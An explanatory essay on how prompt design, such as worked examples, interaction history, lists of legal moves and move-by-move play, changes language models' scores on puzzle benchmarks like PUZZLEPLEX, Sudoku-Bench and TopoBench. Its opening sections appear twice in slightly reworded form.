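# How prompting choices change language models' measured success on puzzles

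## How a language model is tested on a puzzle

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text (the prompt) and writes a reply. Researchers use puzzles such as Sudoku, mazes and number games to measure how well these models reason, usually by the success rate, the share of puzzles a model solves. The success rate depends on both the model and how the researchers present the puzzle: whether the prompt contains a solved example, whether a surrounding program has the model explore several lines of play, whether earlier moves stay in the prompt, and whether the prompt lists the legal moves.

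Elicitation is everything evaluators do to get a model to show what it can do, short of retraining it. A simple form is to ask the model to reason before it answers, as *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did with Sudoku and three other kinds of puzzle. The reasoning the model writes is called its chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, and these models can score much higher than general-purpose ones. When *FINEREASON* tested whether models could tell if a half-filled Sudoku still had a solution, the reasoning model o1 was right 81.0% of the time and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, 52.4%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

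Some reasoning models also let the evaluator set how much they reason. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 300 logic puzzles at several of these settings, without retraining it between runs. The model solved one puzzle with reasoning off and 81 at the highest setting, even though more than a third of the requests at that setting failed before returning an answer.

Puzzles suit this kind of measurement because a program can check the answer exactly. *Puzzle Solving using Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Giadikiaroglou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rule-based puzzles from riddles and other problems that rely on knowledge of the world. The rules state what counts as winning, which moves are legal or how a move changes the board. Many rule-based puzzles are also deterministic, meaning that the same move on the same board always gives the same new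 board. Exact checking can still take work. Chen and colleagues could write the rules of Sudoku as code, but the clues in logic grid puzzles are in English, so they had GPT-4o translate the clues into code and verified the result by hand.

A program can also generate new puzzles, which matters because a model's training text may include old ones and their solutions. For Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, a research group sampled random games, advanced them to the middle and kept positions with a single best next move. The group does not disclose the game, so that developers cannot prepare for it. Waugh instead took puzzles from a Japanese community site whose members consider it bad manners to post solutions.

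### The parts of a test

One small example is Tidy Tower, a puzzle that Dennis Shasha published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023 and that *PUZZLEPLEX* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turned into a test for language models. The tower is a stack of cubes, each with a red, a yellow, a blue and a green side. The player has to make all the cubes show the same colour at the front. Rotating a cube once brings its next colour to the front, in the order red, yellow, blue, green and back to red, and also turns every cube above it.

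Suppose the front faces of a four-cube tower are R G G B from bottom to top, and a move is one turn at one cube. A turn at cube 2 also moves cubes 3 and 4, so the two greens become red and the blue becomes green, which gives R R R G. A turn at cube 4 then changes only the top cube, which gives R R R R.

The published puzzle also has a move that the four-cube example leaves out, in which the player holds one cube still while rotating another below it. Under the written rule, the cubes beneath the rotated cube turn too, but in the worked solution printed below the rule, they stay still. A model given only the written rule may therefore be playing a slightly different game from a model also given the solution.

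One particular puzzle to solve, such as the tower R G G B, is an instance. Its present position is the state: R G G B at the start, R R R G after the first move. Around the model sits a harness, the program that builds the prompts, applies the moves, checks the rules and keeps the score. (Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "evaluation harness" in much this sense, for the infrastructure that runs a test from end to end.)

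The harness first sends a prompt with the rules, the state and an answer format. The format matters because a program has to find the move in whatever the model writes. For the tower, the format could be the word "turn" followed by a cube number. The Sudoku prompt in *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) requires a single placement, written as row, column and digit inside a pair of answer tags, with no other text.

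After each reply, the harness extracts the move, checks that it is legal, applies it and compares the new state with the goal. At the end it counts the instances solved. Differences between success rates are given in percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 30% is ten points. When there are few instances, each one has a large effect on the rate. Waugh used 15 puzzles of each type, so one more solution raises the rate for that type by 6.7 points. Waugh also ran each test only once. Some benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) also give partial credit. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) counts the correct digits a model places before its first mistake, which makes it possible to compare models that solve no puzzles.

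### Whole solutions and single moves

An evaluator can ask for the whole solution at once. The model receives R G G B and has to reply with the full list of moves: turn 2, turn 4. The evaluator doesn't show it the tower between moves, so the model has to keep track of the colors itself, in its chain of thought if it writes one. Suppose it correctly picks cube 2 but misses that cube 4 turns as well. It will then treat the top cube as still blue, two turns short of red, and answer with turn 2, turn 4, turn 4. Every move in that list is legal, but the tower ends as R R R Y instead of all red.

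In move-by-move play, the model names one move, and the harness applies it and sends back the new state, R R R G. The harness now keeps track of the board, and the slip with the top cube is much less likely because the prompt shows that cube as green. In benchmarks, whole-solution play is often called "single-shot" or even "one-shot". More commonly, a one-shot prompt means a prompt with one worked example, and a few-shot prompt means one with several, regardless of how many moves the model gives per reply.

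In Waugh's test, puzzles were easier for models to solve move by move than in a single reply. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 20.2% of 84 puzzles in a single reply and 56.0% move by move. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking improved less on the same puzzles, from 28.6% to 33.3%. Without extended thinking, it solved none of 30 puzzles in a single reply and nine of them move by move.

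Seely and colleagues gave 100 Sudoku variants to models from early 2025, asking once for a complete solution and once for a step-by-step solution, with the testing software displaying the updated grid after each reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11% either way. On the fifteen smallest grids, it solved nine when asked for a complete solution and eleven step by step, while one of the smaller Qwen models fell from seven to one.

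The models and puzzles differ between these tests, which may explain most of the difference in results. The tests also treat mistakes differently. In *Sudoku-Bench*, the first wrong digit ended the run. Waugh's harness let a model request a check of the board, reported which rule it had broken, and allowed it to clear the board and start over. Half of the attempts took 29 turns or more, and the longest took 1,221. I would not credit the gain in Waugh's test only to having a program keep track of the board, because the program also pointed out errors.

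## How a language model is tested on a puzzle

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text (the prompt) and writes a reply. Researchers use Sudoku, mazes, number games and similar puzzles to test how well these models reason, and they usually measure the success rate, which is the share of puzzles a model solves. The success rate depends on both the model and how researchers present the puzzle: whether the prompt contains a solved example, whether a surrounding program has the model explore several sequences of moves, whether earlier moves stay in the prompt, and whether the prompt lists the legal moves.

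Evaluators use the term elicitation for everything they do, short of retraining a model, to get it to show what it can do. A simple form is to ask for reasoning before the answer, as *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did with Sudoku and three other kinds of puzzle. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is its chain of thought. A reasoning model is one whose developers have trained it to produce a long chain of thought before it answers, and it can do much better than a general-purpose model. *FINEREASON* had models judge whether a half-filled Sudoku still had a solution, where guessing gives 50%. The reasoning model o1 was right 81.0% of the time and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, 52.4%.

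Some reasoning models also let the evaluator set how much they reason. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 300 logic puzzles at several of these settings. The model solved one puzzle with reasoning off and 81 at the highest setting, even though more than a third of the requests at that setting failed before returning an answer.

Puzzles suit this kind of measurement because a program can check the answer exactly. In *Puzzle Solving using Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Giadikiaroglou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) distinguish rule-based puzzles, which specify how to win, which moves are legal or how a move changes the board, from riddles and other problems that require knowledge of the world. Many rule-based puzzles are also deterministic, meaning that the same move on the same board always gives the same new board. Exact checking can still take work. Chen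 and colleagues could write the rules of Sudoku as code, but logic grid puzzles have clues in English, so they had GPT-4o translate the clues into code and then verified the result by hand.

A program can also generate fresh puzzles, which matters because a model's training text may include old ones and their solutions. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* sampled random games, played them forward to the middle and kept positions with a single best next move. It does not name the game, so that developers cannot prepare for it. Waugh instead took human-made puzzles from a Japanese community site whose members consider it bad manners to post solutions.

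### The parts of a test

Tidy Tower is a small puzzle that illustrates all the parts of a test. Dennis Shasha published it in *Communications of the ACM* in 2023, and *PUZZLEPLEX* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a test for language models. The tower is a stack of cubes, each with a red, a yellow, a blue and a green side. The player has to make the fronts of all the cubes show the same colour. Rotating a cube once brings its next colour to the front, in the order red, yellow, blue, green, then red again, and every cube above it turns with it.

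Suppose the front faces of a four-cube tower are R G G B from bottom to top, and each move is a turn at one cube. Turning cube 2 also turns cubes 3 and 4, so the two greens become red and the blue becomes green, which gives R R R G. Turning cube 4 then changes only the top cube, which gives R R R R.

In the published puzzle, the player can also hold one cube still while rotating another below it, a move that the four-cube example leaves out. Under the written rule for this move, the cubes beneath the rotated cube turn too, but in the worked solution printed below the rule, they stay still. A model that receives only the written rule may therefore be solving a slightly different puzzle from a model that also receives the solution.

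One particular puzzle to solve, such as the tower R G G B, is an instance. Its present position is the state: R G G B at the start, R R R G after the first move. Around the model sits a harness, the program that builds the prompts, applies the moves, checks the rules and keeps the score. (Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "evaluation harness" in much this sense, for the infrastructure that runs a test from end to end.)

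The harness first sends a prompt with the rules, the state and an answer format. The format matters because a program has to find the move in whatever the model writes. For the tower, the format could be the word "turn" followed by a cube number. The Sudoku prompt in *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) allows only one placement, giving row, column and digit, inside a pair of answer tags, and no other text.

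The harness extracts the move from the model's reply, checks that it is legal, applies it and compares the new state with the goal. At the end it counts the solved instances. Differences between success rates are in percentage points, so a rise from 20% to 30% is ten points. When there are few instances, a single extra solution changes the rate considerably. Waugh used 15 puzzles of each type, so one more solution raises the rate for that type by 6.7 points. Waugh also ran each test only once. Some benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) also give partial credit. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) counted the correct digits that a model placed before its first mistake, which can distinguish between models that solve no puzzles.

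### Whole solutions and single moves

An evaluator can ask for the whole solution at once. The model receives R G G B and has to reply with the full list of moves, "turn 2, turn 4". It isn't shown the tower after each turn, so it has to keep track of the colors itself, in its chain of thought if it writes one. If it correctly picks cube 2 but overlooks that cube 4 turns as well, it will treat the top cube as still blue, two turns away from red, and answer "turn 2, turn 4, turn 4". Every move in that list is legal, but the tower ends as R R R Y instead of R R R R.

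In move-by-move play, the model gives one move, and the harness applies it and sends back the new state, R R R G. Because the harness now keeps track of the board and the prompt shows the top cube as green, the mistake about that cube is much less likely. In benchmarks, whole-solution play is often called "single-shot" or even "one-shot". More commonly, a one-shot prompt is one that contains one worked example, and a few-shot prompt contains several, regardless of how many moves the model gives per reply.

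In Waugh's test, models solved more puzzles when they played move by move than when they answered in a single reply. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting rose from 20.2% to 56.0% on the same 84 puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking gained less, from 28.6% to 33.3%. Without extended thinking, it solved none of 30 puzzles in a single reply and nine of them move by move.

Seely and colleagues did not find this pattern. They tested models from early 2025 on 100 Sudoku puzzles, most of them variants with unusual rules. They asked for each solution once in full and once step by step, and in the step-by-step format the harness displayed the updated grid after each reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 11% of the puzzles in each format. On the fifteen smallest grids, it solved nine when asked for the full solution and eleven step by step, while Qwen 3 30B, a much smaller model, solved seven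 in full and one step by step.

These tests used different models and puzzles, which may explain most of the difference in their results. They also handled mistakes differently. In *Sudoku-Bench*, the first wrong digit ended the run. Waugh's harness let a model request a check of the board, reported which rule the model had broken, and let it clear the board and start over. The median attempt took 29 turns and the longest took 1,221. The gain in Waugh's test therefore combines the effects of a program that keeps track of the board and one that points out errors, and the figures don't separate the two.

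### The second move under four prompts

A language model keeps no memory between calls. For earlier moves to affect its reply, the harness has to send them again. The earlier prompts, moves and replies that it resends are called the interaction history. Evaluators measure the effect of a prompt change against a plain prompt, called the baseline prompt. It contains the rules, the current puzzle and the answer format, and in move-by-move play it normally includes the history too. With the tower at R R R G, the model would receive the following prompt:

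| Prompt | What the model receives before the second move |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Rules and answer format; the starting tower R G G B; its own first reply, turn 2; the present tower R R R G |
| With a worked example | All of the baseline, plus a different tower with its solution: B Y Y Y becomes B B B B after one turn at cube 2 |
| Without history | Rules and answer format; the present tower R R R G |
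| With a list of moves | All of the baseline, plus the legal moves: turn 1, turn 2, turn 3, turn 4 |

For this tower the shortest prompt still contains everything that the second move requires, which is not so for every puzzle.

A search program would call the model differently. It would send R G G B and ask for several candidate moves, then send back each resulting tower and ask how promising it looks. The program, which may hold many towers at once, decides which to extend. This method is called tree of thoughts.

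Published baselines usually include more than the one in the table, and a gain "over the baseline" depends on what that baseline already contained. Waugh describes the prompts in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* as unoptimised baselines, but they are already one-shot prompts because they include a solved puzzle of the same type. The Sudoku prompt in *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) gives the original puzzle, the current board, the result of the last move and a list of the empty cells at every turn. That list shows where a digit can go but not which digits fit, so it is only part of a list of legal moves. Baselines also differ in how much history they include. Seely and colleagues kept only the first prompt and the model's five most recent replies, while *ING-VP* (2024), a set of six simple games including Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, has separate settings with and without history.

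### How a run fails

A model may make an illegal move, such as "turn 5" on the four-cube tower, which has no fifth cube, or a repeated digit in a Sudoku row. Long and colleagues end the game at that point, so the model fails the whole instance. Waugh's harness reports the broken rule on request and lets the model continue, so the same error only adds a few turns.

A model can also fail without breaking any rule, by returning to old positions until it has used up its allowed moves. For example, four turns at the same cube bring the tower back to where it was. This cannot happen in puzzles where each move fills a cell permanently, such as Sudoku without an eraser.

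A harness can't read some answers, even when they describe the right move. "Rotate the top one" describes the right second move, but a harness that looks for a cube number won't find one. Long and colleagues give a model up to five attempts at a readable move before it loses the game. Even so, the small open model Gemma-3-27B lost 44% of its games across their puzzles because it didn't follow the format, compared with 1% for GPT-4.1. When a model scores low for this reason, an evaluator learns little about whether it could find the move.

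A model can also stop early, either by declaring R R R G finished or by giving up. Seely and colleagues list "surrender" among the recurring failures in their whole-solution test. Anthropic distinguishes between a transcript, the full record of a run, and an outcome, the final state of the environment. The harness has to score the outcome, which here is the tower itself, whatever the model wrote about it. Harnesses can also discourage stopping. When a model in Waugh's move-by-move test replied with text before completing the puzzle, the program automatically prompted it to keep going, though the model could still forfeit through a separate command.

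Some runs fail because of technical errors rather than the model's mistakes. Of the 30 move-by-move runs by Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, nine ended in a solution, one ended in a wrong answer, and 20 stopped early because of timeouts or other technical errors. The model's published success rate of 30% counts those 20 runs as failures.

The four changes to the prompt address different failures. A list of legal moves should reduce both illegal moves and unreadable answers, since the model can copy an entry. A worked example shows the answer format and may clarify a rule. Deleting the history removes early mistakes that the model might build on, but it also removes the record of positions already visited, so the model could circle back to them more often. A search program can keep that record itself and return to an earlier position when a line of play fails. How much each change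 helps depends on which failures occurred without it. On the four-cube tower, for example, every turn at an existing cube is legal, so a list of legal moves rules out almost nothing.

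## One experiment that tried all four changes

In a small experiment in *PUZZLEPLEX*, the benchmark behind the Tidy Tower test, Long and colleagues tried all four changes on the same two models and two puzzles. Some of the effects were very large. When the prompt left out the interaction history, o4-mini went from solving none of the towers to solving all of them. But the paper describes the experiment only briefly, and details elsewhere in it suggest that the conditions may have differed in more than the prompt.

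The full benchmark, published in October 2025, has 15 puzzles. Some are for one player and some for two, some involve chance, and two use images. Long and colleagues wrote an ordinary program to play each puzzle for comparison, and tested eleven models at an easy and a normal level. In one setting the models played the puzzles directly, and in the other they wrote code to play them. When playing directly, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the ordinary programs averaged 0.70.

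The prompting experiment was much smaller. It used two OpenAI models from April 2025, the general-purpose GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o4-mini. The puzzles were Tidy Tower and a two-player game called SudoKill.

### The rules of SudoKill

In SudoKill, two players take turns writing digits into one partly filled Sudoku grid, where no digit may appear twice in a row, a column or a three-by-three box. The first player to break that rule loses, so each tries to leave the other without a legal digit to play. In Shasha's *Sudokill*, the opening player may use any empty cell. After that, each player must use an empty cell in the same row or column as the opponent's last move, or any empty cell if that row and column are full. In the *PUZZLEPLEX* version, a player who picks a cell outside the permitted row and column also loses.

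In one of Long and colleagues' examples, the opponent has just written a 9 in the top right corner of a nearly full grid. The top row is now full, so the player has to use one of the two empty cells in the right-hand column. The player writes a 4 in the upper one, at the end of the second row. That leaves the opponent one empty cell in the second row and one in the right-hand column, and any digit in either cell breaks a rule. The second row lacks only a 3, but the column that crosses it at the empty cell already has a 3. The other cell's row lacks only a 9, but the right-hand column already has the 9 in the corner.

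A player can also lose by mistake. In a variant with separate row and column players, published in Scientific American's *Puzzling Adventures*, an illegal move loses the game "even by accident". Players can avoid such mistakes by following the rules carefully, but they need to plan ahead to set traps. The program that won in Shasha's course in 2008 used minimax, a method that looks several moves ahead and assumes the opponent will always choose the most damaging reply.

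### The scores

A score of 1.00 means the model solved every tower or won every game. All the scores are multiples of 0.10, which is consistent with ten games per table cell, so a single game can change a score by 0.10.

| Model and prompt | Tidy Tower, easy | Tidy Tower, normal | SudoKill, easy | SudoKill, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| with one worked example | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
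| with tree of thoughts | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| without history | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| with legal moves | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| o4-mini, baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| with one worked example | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| with tree of thoughts | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| without history | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| with legal moves | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

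The changes had very different effects on the two puzzles. On Tidy Tower, removing the history worked best, and tree of thoughts also helped a great deal. On SudoKill, neither made much difference. Only the list of legal moves produced a large gain there, mainly for GPT-4.1, which overtook o4-mini.

Long and colleagues describe the effect of a worked example as negligible, and six of the eight scores stayed the same. The other two scores were on easy SudoKill, where o4-mini gained ten points and GPT-4.1 lost twenty. They also write that the list of legal moves helps consistently. It raised seven of the eight scores, but GPT-4.1 still solved none of the normal towers with it.

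The paper's claim that o4-mini benefits more from the prompting strategies than GPT-4.1 holds only on average. Across the four columns, the list raised o4-mini's score by an average of 47.5 points and GPT-4.1's by 37.5, and o4-mini gained 7.5 to 10 points more than GPT-4.1 from each of the other three changes. With ten games per cell, these gaps amount to three or four games in forty. On SudoKill, however, the list raised GPT-4.1's score by 30 points on the easy level and 60 on the normal level, compared with 10 and 20 for o4-mini. This is probably because GPT-4.1 makes illegal moves more often. Across the benchmark, it broke the rules in 32% of its games and o4-mini in 19%.

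Long and colleagues suggest that removing the history helped because a model's past reasoning may mislead it. But removing it did not consistently help on SudoKill, where GPT-4.1 dropped ten points at both levels, while o4-mini stayed level on easy and gained ten points on normal. SudoKill games last only about three turns per player, so there may have been too little history to do much harm.

### Whether Tidy Tower had a history to remove

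Removing the history requires earlier turns, and Tidy Tower has none. Long and colleagues class it among their single-player deterministic puzzles, which they call "single-pass" and say involve no multi-round interaction. In the play statistics, each Tidy Tower game took exactly one turn, in which the model saw the tower once and replied with a whole solution.

Perhaps the prompting experiment instead used move-by-move play for Tidy Tower even at baseline. The models would then have failed every time despite seeing the updated tower after each move, and the only change would have been removing their earlier replies. The paper's explanation is right only if something like this is true.

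It is also possible that only the no-history condition used move-by-move play. Both models' baseline scores match their scores in the main results, which came from single replies, so these may well be the same games, although matching zeros are weak evidence. In that case, much of the gain could come from the harness keeping track of the tower. A model that sees the current tower can look for the lowest cube that doesn't match the one below it and turn that cube until it does. This requires no memory and hardly any planning, so scores of 0.90 to 1.00 would be unsurprising.

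The published description doesn't make clear whether the conditions differed in how the model played. "History" could conceivably mean a model's earlier, unreadable attempts at the same reply, though removing a few badly formatted replies would be very unlikely to take both models from solving no towers to solving nearly all of them. Until someone checks the code or repeats the experiment, the jump of 90 to 100 points can't be treated as a measure of history's effect alone.

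### Why nearly every model scored zero

At baseline, ten of the eleven models in the main test solved no Tidy Tower puzzles at either level, and the eleventh, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, scored 0.20 on the normal level only. These zeros are strange because some of the same models did well on puzzles that look harder. For example, o4-mini scored 0.93 and 0.92 on a puzzle about planning a day of sightseeing around opening hours and travel times. Illegal or unreadable answers can't explain the zeros, because 99% of Tidy Tower games ended normally.

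A limit on the number of moves might explain the gap between the scores of 0.00 and 1.00. In *Tidy Towers*, Sanchorawala asks a single player to use as few rotations as possible. The *PUZZLEPLEX* rules require only a tidy tower, but the example beneath them sets a limit of eight moves. The example tower has 14 cubes and no two neighbours match, so working upwards and turning each cube to match the one below would take 13 moves, even if a turn through several colours counts as one. If the harness enforced a limit like this at baseline but not in the other conditions, the two scores would come from different tasks.

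The models may also have misunderstood what happens when a player holds a cube, because the written rule and the worked solution in *PUZZLEPLEX* differ on whether the cubes below the rotated one also turn. In the worked solution and in Sanchorawala's rules, they stay still. If the harness also keeps them still, a model that follows the written rule will track the wrong tower after its first hold, and it never sees the correct one when it answers in a single reply.

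Both models still scored 0.00 when given a worked example, which should have cleared up that confusion. The example printed in the paper contains a mistake that may have made it less useful. One step changes a cube from yellow to red in a single turn, but the stated colour order requires three. It is unclear whether the one-shot prompt used this example. The baseline prompt may already have included it along with the rules, in which case the one-shot prompt would have added a second example.

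### What the search and the list added

Tree of thoughts may have changed the same things as removing the history. Long and colleagues don't say in their account of the results what each call from the search program contained. If each call contained only the rules and one unfinished tower, the model received no interaction history and no longer had to keep track of the colours by itself. Long and colleagues point out that the no-history prompt did better than tree of thoughts at a much lower cost, which is true for both models at both levels of Tidy Tower. If both methods showed the model the current tower, that shared feature could explain most of their advantage over the baseline, and the search itself may have added nothing.

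The effect of the list on Tidy Tower is harder to explain. It raised o4-mini's score on the easy towers from 0.00 to 1.00 and GPT-4.1's from 0.00 to 0.60. Long and colleagues introduced the list because many models lose by making illegal moves, but models rarely made them in this puzzle. Under Sanchorawala's rules, each move turns an unbroken run of cubes, and a tower of *n* cubes has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 such runs. The 14-cube tower has 105, or 315 possible moves if turns through one, two and three colours count separately. These moves are legal whatever the cubes' colours, so a plain list of them gives no hint about which one to choose.

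The list may have helped in other ways. If the harness produced a new list for each position, the model must have been playing move by move. If each entry also showed the resulting tower, the model no longer had to work out the colours. Long and colleagues may also have listed only some of the legal moves, which would have narrowed the choice. The description doesn't include a sample list, so readers can't tell which of these happened, or why GPT-4.1 gained nothing on the normal towers.

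### What the SudoKill scores depend on

SudoKill games have several turns, so there was a history to remove. Removing it could also remove necessary information, because the legal cells depend on the opponent's last move, which the board alone doesn't identify. The paper's examples state that move in words. If the no-history prompt did the same, the model still had all the information it needed. Otherwise it had to guess which row and column to use, which could have cancelled any benefit from a shorter prompt.

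A list of legal moves has a much clearer purpose in SudoKill than in Tidy Tower. Across all the models, only 12% of SudoKill games ended without a rule violation. Those games lasted 7.4 turns per player on average, compared with 3.3 for all games. A violation isn't always a mistake, because a trapped player has to make an illegal move, but the short games suggest that many players broke a rule well before anyone could trap them. How much the list prevents this depends on whether it gives digits as well as cells. The first example in the SudoKill rules lists only the cells a player may use, and a model given such a list could still write the wrong digit.

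The scores also depend on the opponent, which the description of the experiment does not name. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini can't have played only each other at baseline. Nearly every game would have had a winner, so their scores would have added up to about 1.00, but they add up to 0.70 on the easy level and 0.30 on the normal level. The scores are also lower than in the main results, where GPT-4.1 scored 0.45 and 0.40 and o4-mini scored 0.62 and 0.59 against other models and the benchmark's own programs.

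The opponent is most likely the benchmark's own SudoKill program, which plays at random on the easy level and greedily on the normal level. Greedy play usually means taking the move that looks best immediately, without planning ahead. The random version must choose mainly from legal moves, since it could hardly have scored 0.75 in the main results by writing digits without regard to the rules.

If this program was the opponent on the easy level, a player who picked at random from a complete list of legal moves would be playing the same way as the program and should win about half the time. With the list, o4-mini scored 0.50 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.60 on that level, so both scores would be close to what random play achieves. GPT-4.1's 0.70 on the normal level is harder to explain by random play, because the greedy program should beat a random player more often than not.

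## Adding worked examples to the prompt

Adding a single worked example (a solved instance) to the prompt made little difference in the *PUZZLEPLEX* experiment. In other tests, examples have raised a model's score by more than 40 points or lowered it by about 60. The effect depends largely on whether the example supplies something the model lacks.

For Tidy Tower, the example B Y Y Y with the answer "turn 2" shows the answer format. It also shows that the cubes above cube 2 turn with it, which a model may have missed in the written rule. It doesn't show how to find the move. An example that includes reasoning can show this by working up the tower and matching each cube to the one below. A model that imitates this procedure correctly will solve any tower.

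Examples also have drawbacks. They lengthen the prompt, which can make a model less accurate. A model may also anchor on the example, carrying over features that belong only to that case. For instance, a model that has just seen the tower B Y Y Y, which needs a single turn, may stop too early on a tower that needs four.

### The early results

Few-shot prompting became common after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020. GPT-3 solved about 34% of three-digit additions without examples and about 80% with several. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so examples were also the clearest way to indicate the task. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google added reasoning to the examples. Google's PaLM model solved about 18% of a set of school maths problems when its examples gave only the answers, and 57% when they also showed the steps.

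Also in 2022, Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in their examples with random ones, and models did almost as well on classification and multiple-choice questions. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of task it was.

Giadikiaroglou and colleagues wrote in a 2024 survey that examples significantly improve performance on puzzles of every kind. But on one set of logic puzzles in the survey, GPT-4 scored 7% with examples and 21% without.

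### Richer examples on Bridges

Reasoning models write out their steps without being shown an example. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether more detailed examples could still help one of these models.

*TopoBench* has six kinds of grid puzzle with rules that apply to the whole grid, such as drawing a single closed loop. It includes 50 puzzles of each kind at each of three difficulty levels, 900 in all. A model gets one attempt to return the completed grid, and a program marks it right or wrong. The model may use up to 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Of the nine models tested, GPT-5 mini did best on the hard puzzles, solving 24%. DeepSeek V3.2 solved only 10% of the hard puzzles overall but 40% of the hard Bridges puzzles, so its Bridges score could rise or fall noticeably.

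In Bridges, numbered islands lie on a grid, and the player joins them with horizontal and vertical bridges. Each island's number shows how many bridges it must have. Bridges may not cross, at most two may join the same pair of islands, and all the islands must form one connected network.

The standard prompt already contains one small solved puzzle. The island in its top left corner has the number 3 and can reach only two others, a 1 to its right and a 4 below. The 1 can take only one bridge, so the 3's other two bridges must go to the 4. The prompt shows the unsolved and solved grids without explaining this reasoning. The two grids are enough to convey the answer format and the symbols for single and double bridges.

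Maniparambil and colleagues kept this example in their baseline prompt and added advice or further examples to it. They tested each prompt on DeepSeek V3.2 with 50 medium puzzles on a 7×7 grid and 50 hard ones on a 10×10 grid.

| Added to the baseline prompt | Medium | Hard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| One sentence telling the model to backtrack from dead ends | 84% | 28% | 56% |
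| Advice on planning | 78% | 30% | 54% |
| Advice to check and correct the answer | 78% | 24% | 51% |
| One 5×5 example, moves and grids only | 76% | 42% | 59% |
| One 7×7 example with reasoning in words | 86% | 28% | 57% |
| Two examples with reasoning in words | 76% | 30% | 53% |
| One 5×5 example that starts with a plan | 74% | 30% | 52% |
| One example of recovering from a mistake, concise | 86% | 36% | 61% |
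| The same recovery with reasoning in words | 80% | 30% | 55% |

The model solved one more puzzle with the best prompt than with the baseline, so further detail brought it no clear gain. Because every prompt contained the small solved puzzle, the experiment can't show whether a first example helps.

It is less certain whether the additions did harm. On medium puzzles, the nine extended prompts averaged 80%, the same as the baseline. On hard puzzles, they averaged 31%, nine points below the baseline, but the baseline run had only 50 puzzles, so chance could produce a gap of that size. All nine comparisons also rely on the same baseline score, so one lucky run would make every addition look harmful. There is some reason to suspect a lucky run. In another experiment on different hard puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 solved 32% even though the prompt supplied the first steps of the solution. Its score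 on the medium puzzles with the standard prompt also varied, from 88% in the main test to 80% in this one.

### Whether longer prompts crowd out reasoning

Maniparambil and colleagues' results don't fit well with their suggestion that a longer prompt leaves less space for the model's reasoning. That would lower scores most on hard puzzles, where the model reasons longest. But adding a single sentence about backtracking came with a 12-point drop on hard puzzles, while adding the much longer example of moves and grids came with a two-point rise. The lowest score on hard puzzles, 24%, came with a short piece of advice.

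The model also seems to have had plenty of space. It used about 25,600 tokens on average for a hard Bridges puzzle, a quarter of what the test allowed. The longer recovery example ran to about 140 lines, probably a few thousand tokens at most. As a control in their study of injected errors, Maniparambil and colleagues lengthened a partial solution by repeating correct moves. The model solved 32% of hard Bridges puzzles both with and without the repetition.

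They also suggest that examples tie the model to methods that work only on simpler puzzles. The scores with the 7×7 example fit this idea, since they were higher on 7×7 puzzles and lower on 10×10 puzzles. But the sentence about backtracking produced nearly the same two scores without showing the model an example puzzle.

Scores fell much further with examples in another test, and length may be part of the reason. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on competition maths problems. Ministral 3 solved 87.5% of them when told just to work step by step. It solved 68.1% when the prompt included three of its own correct solutions to other problems, chosen at random, and only 26.5% when the three were chosen for their similarity to the new problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a long prompt can cancel the benefit of useful examples.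 But the two sets of solutions also differed in content, so these scores don't show how much of the drop from 68.1% to 26.5% came from length.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested whether examples hurt a model's performance through their content or through the length they add to the prompt. Llama 3.3 70B sorted 58.3% of news texts into the right category without examples and 55.9% with them. When Ovcharov kept the prompt just as long but blocked the model from drawing on the examples as it chose its answer, the score rose to 59.3%. This suggests that the content of the examples lowered the score, but the rise was only seven texts out of 204.

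### Examples and reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains the best-known warning against examples. It states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance and advises users to describe the problem and the output format directly. It gives no figures with this advice.

One possible reason is that the usual examples date from the time of weaker models, so their short solutions may hold a reasoning model back. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this with long solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written. For each new problem, they retrieved the most similar solved ones as examples. They tested five reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions).

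Every model did worse on both tests when given examples, and more examples lowered accuracy further. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses on the science questions were smaller, at most 8%. Weak examples can't explain this result. Prompt length could explain part of it, because each added example was long and the experiment didn't control for length.

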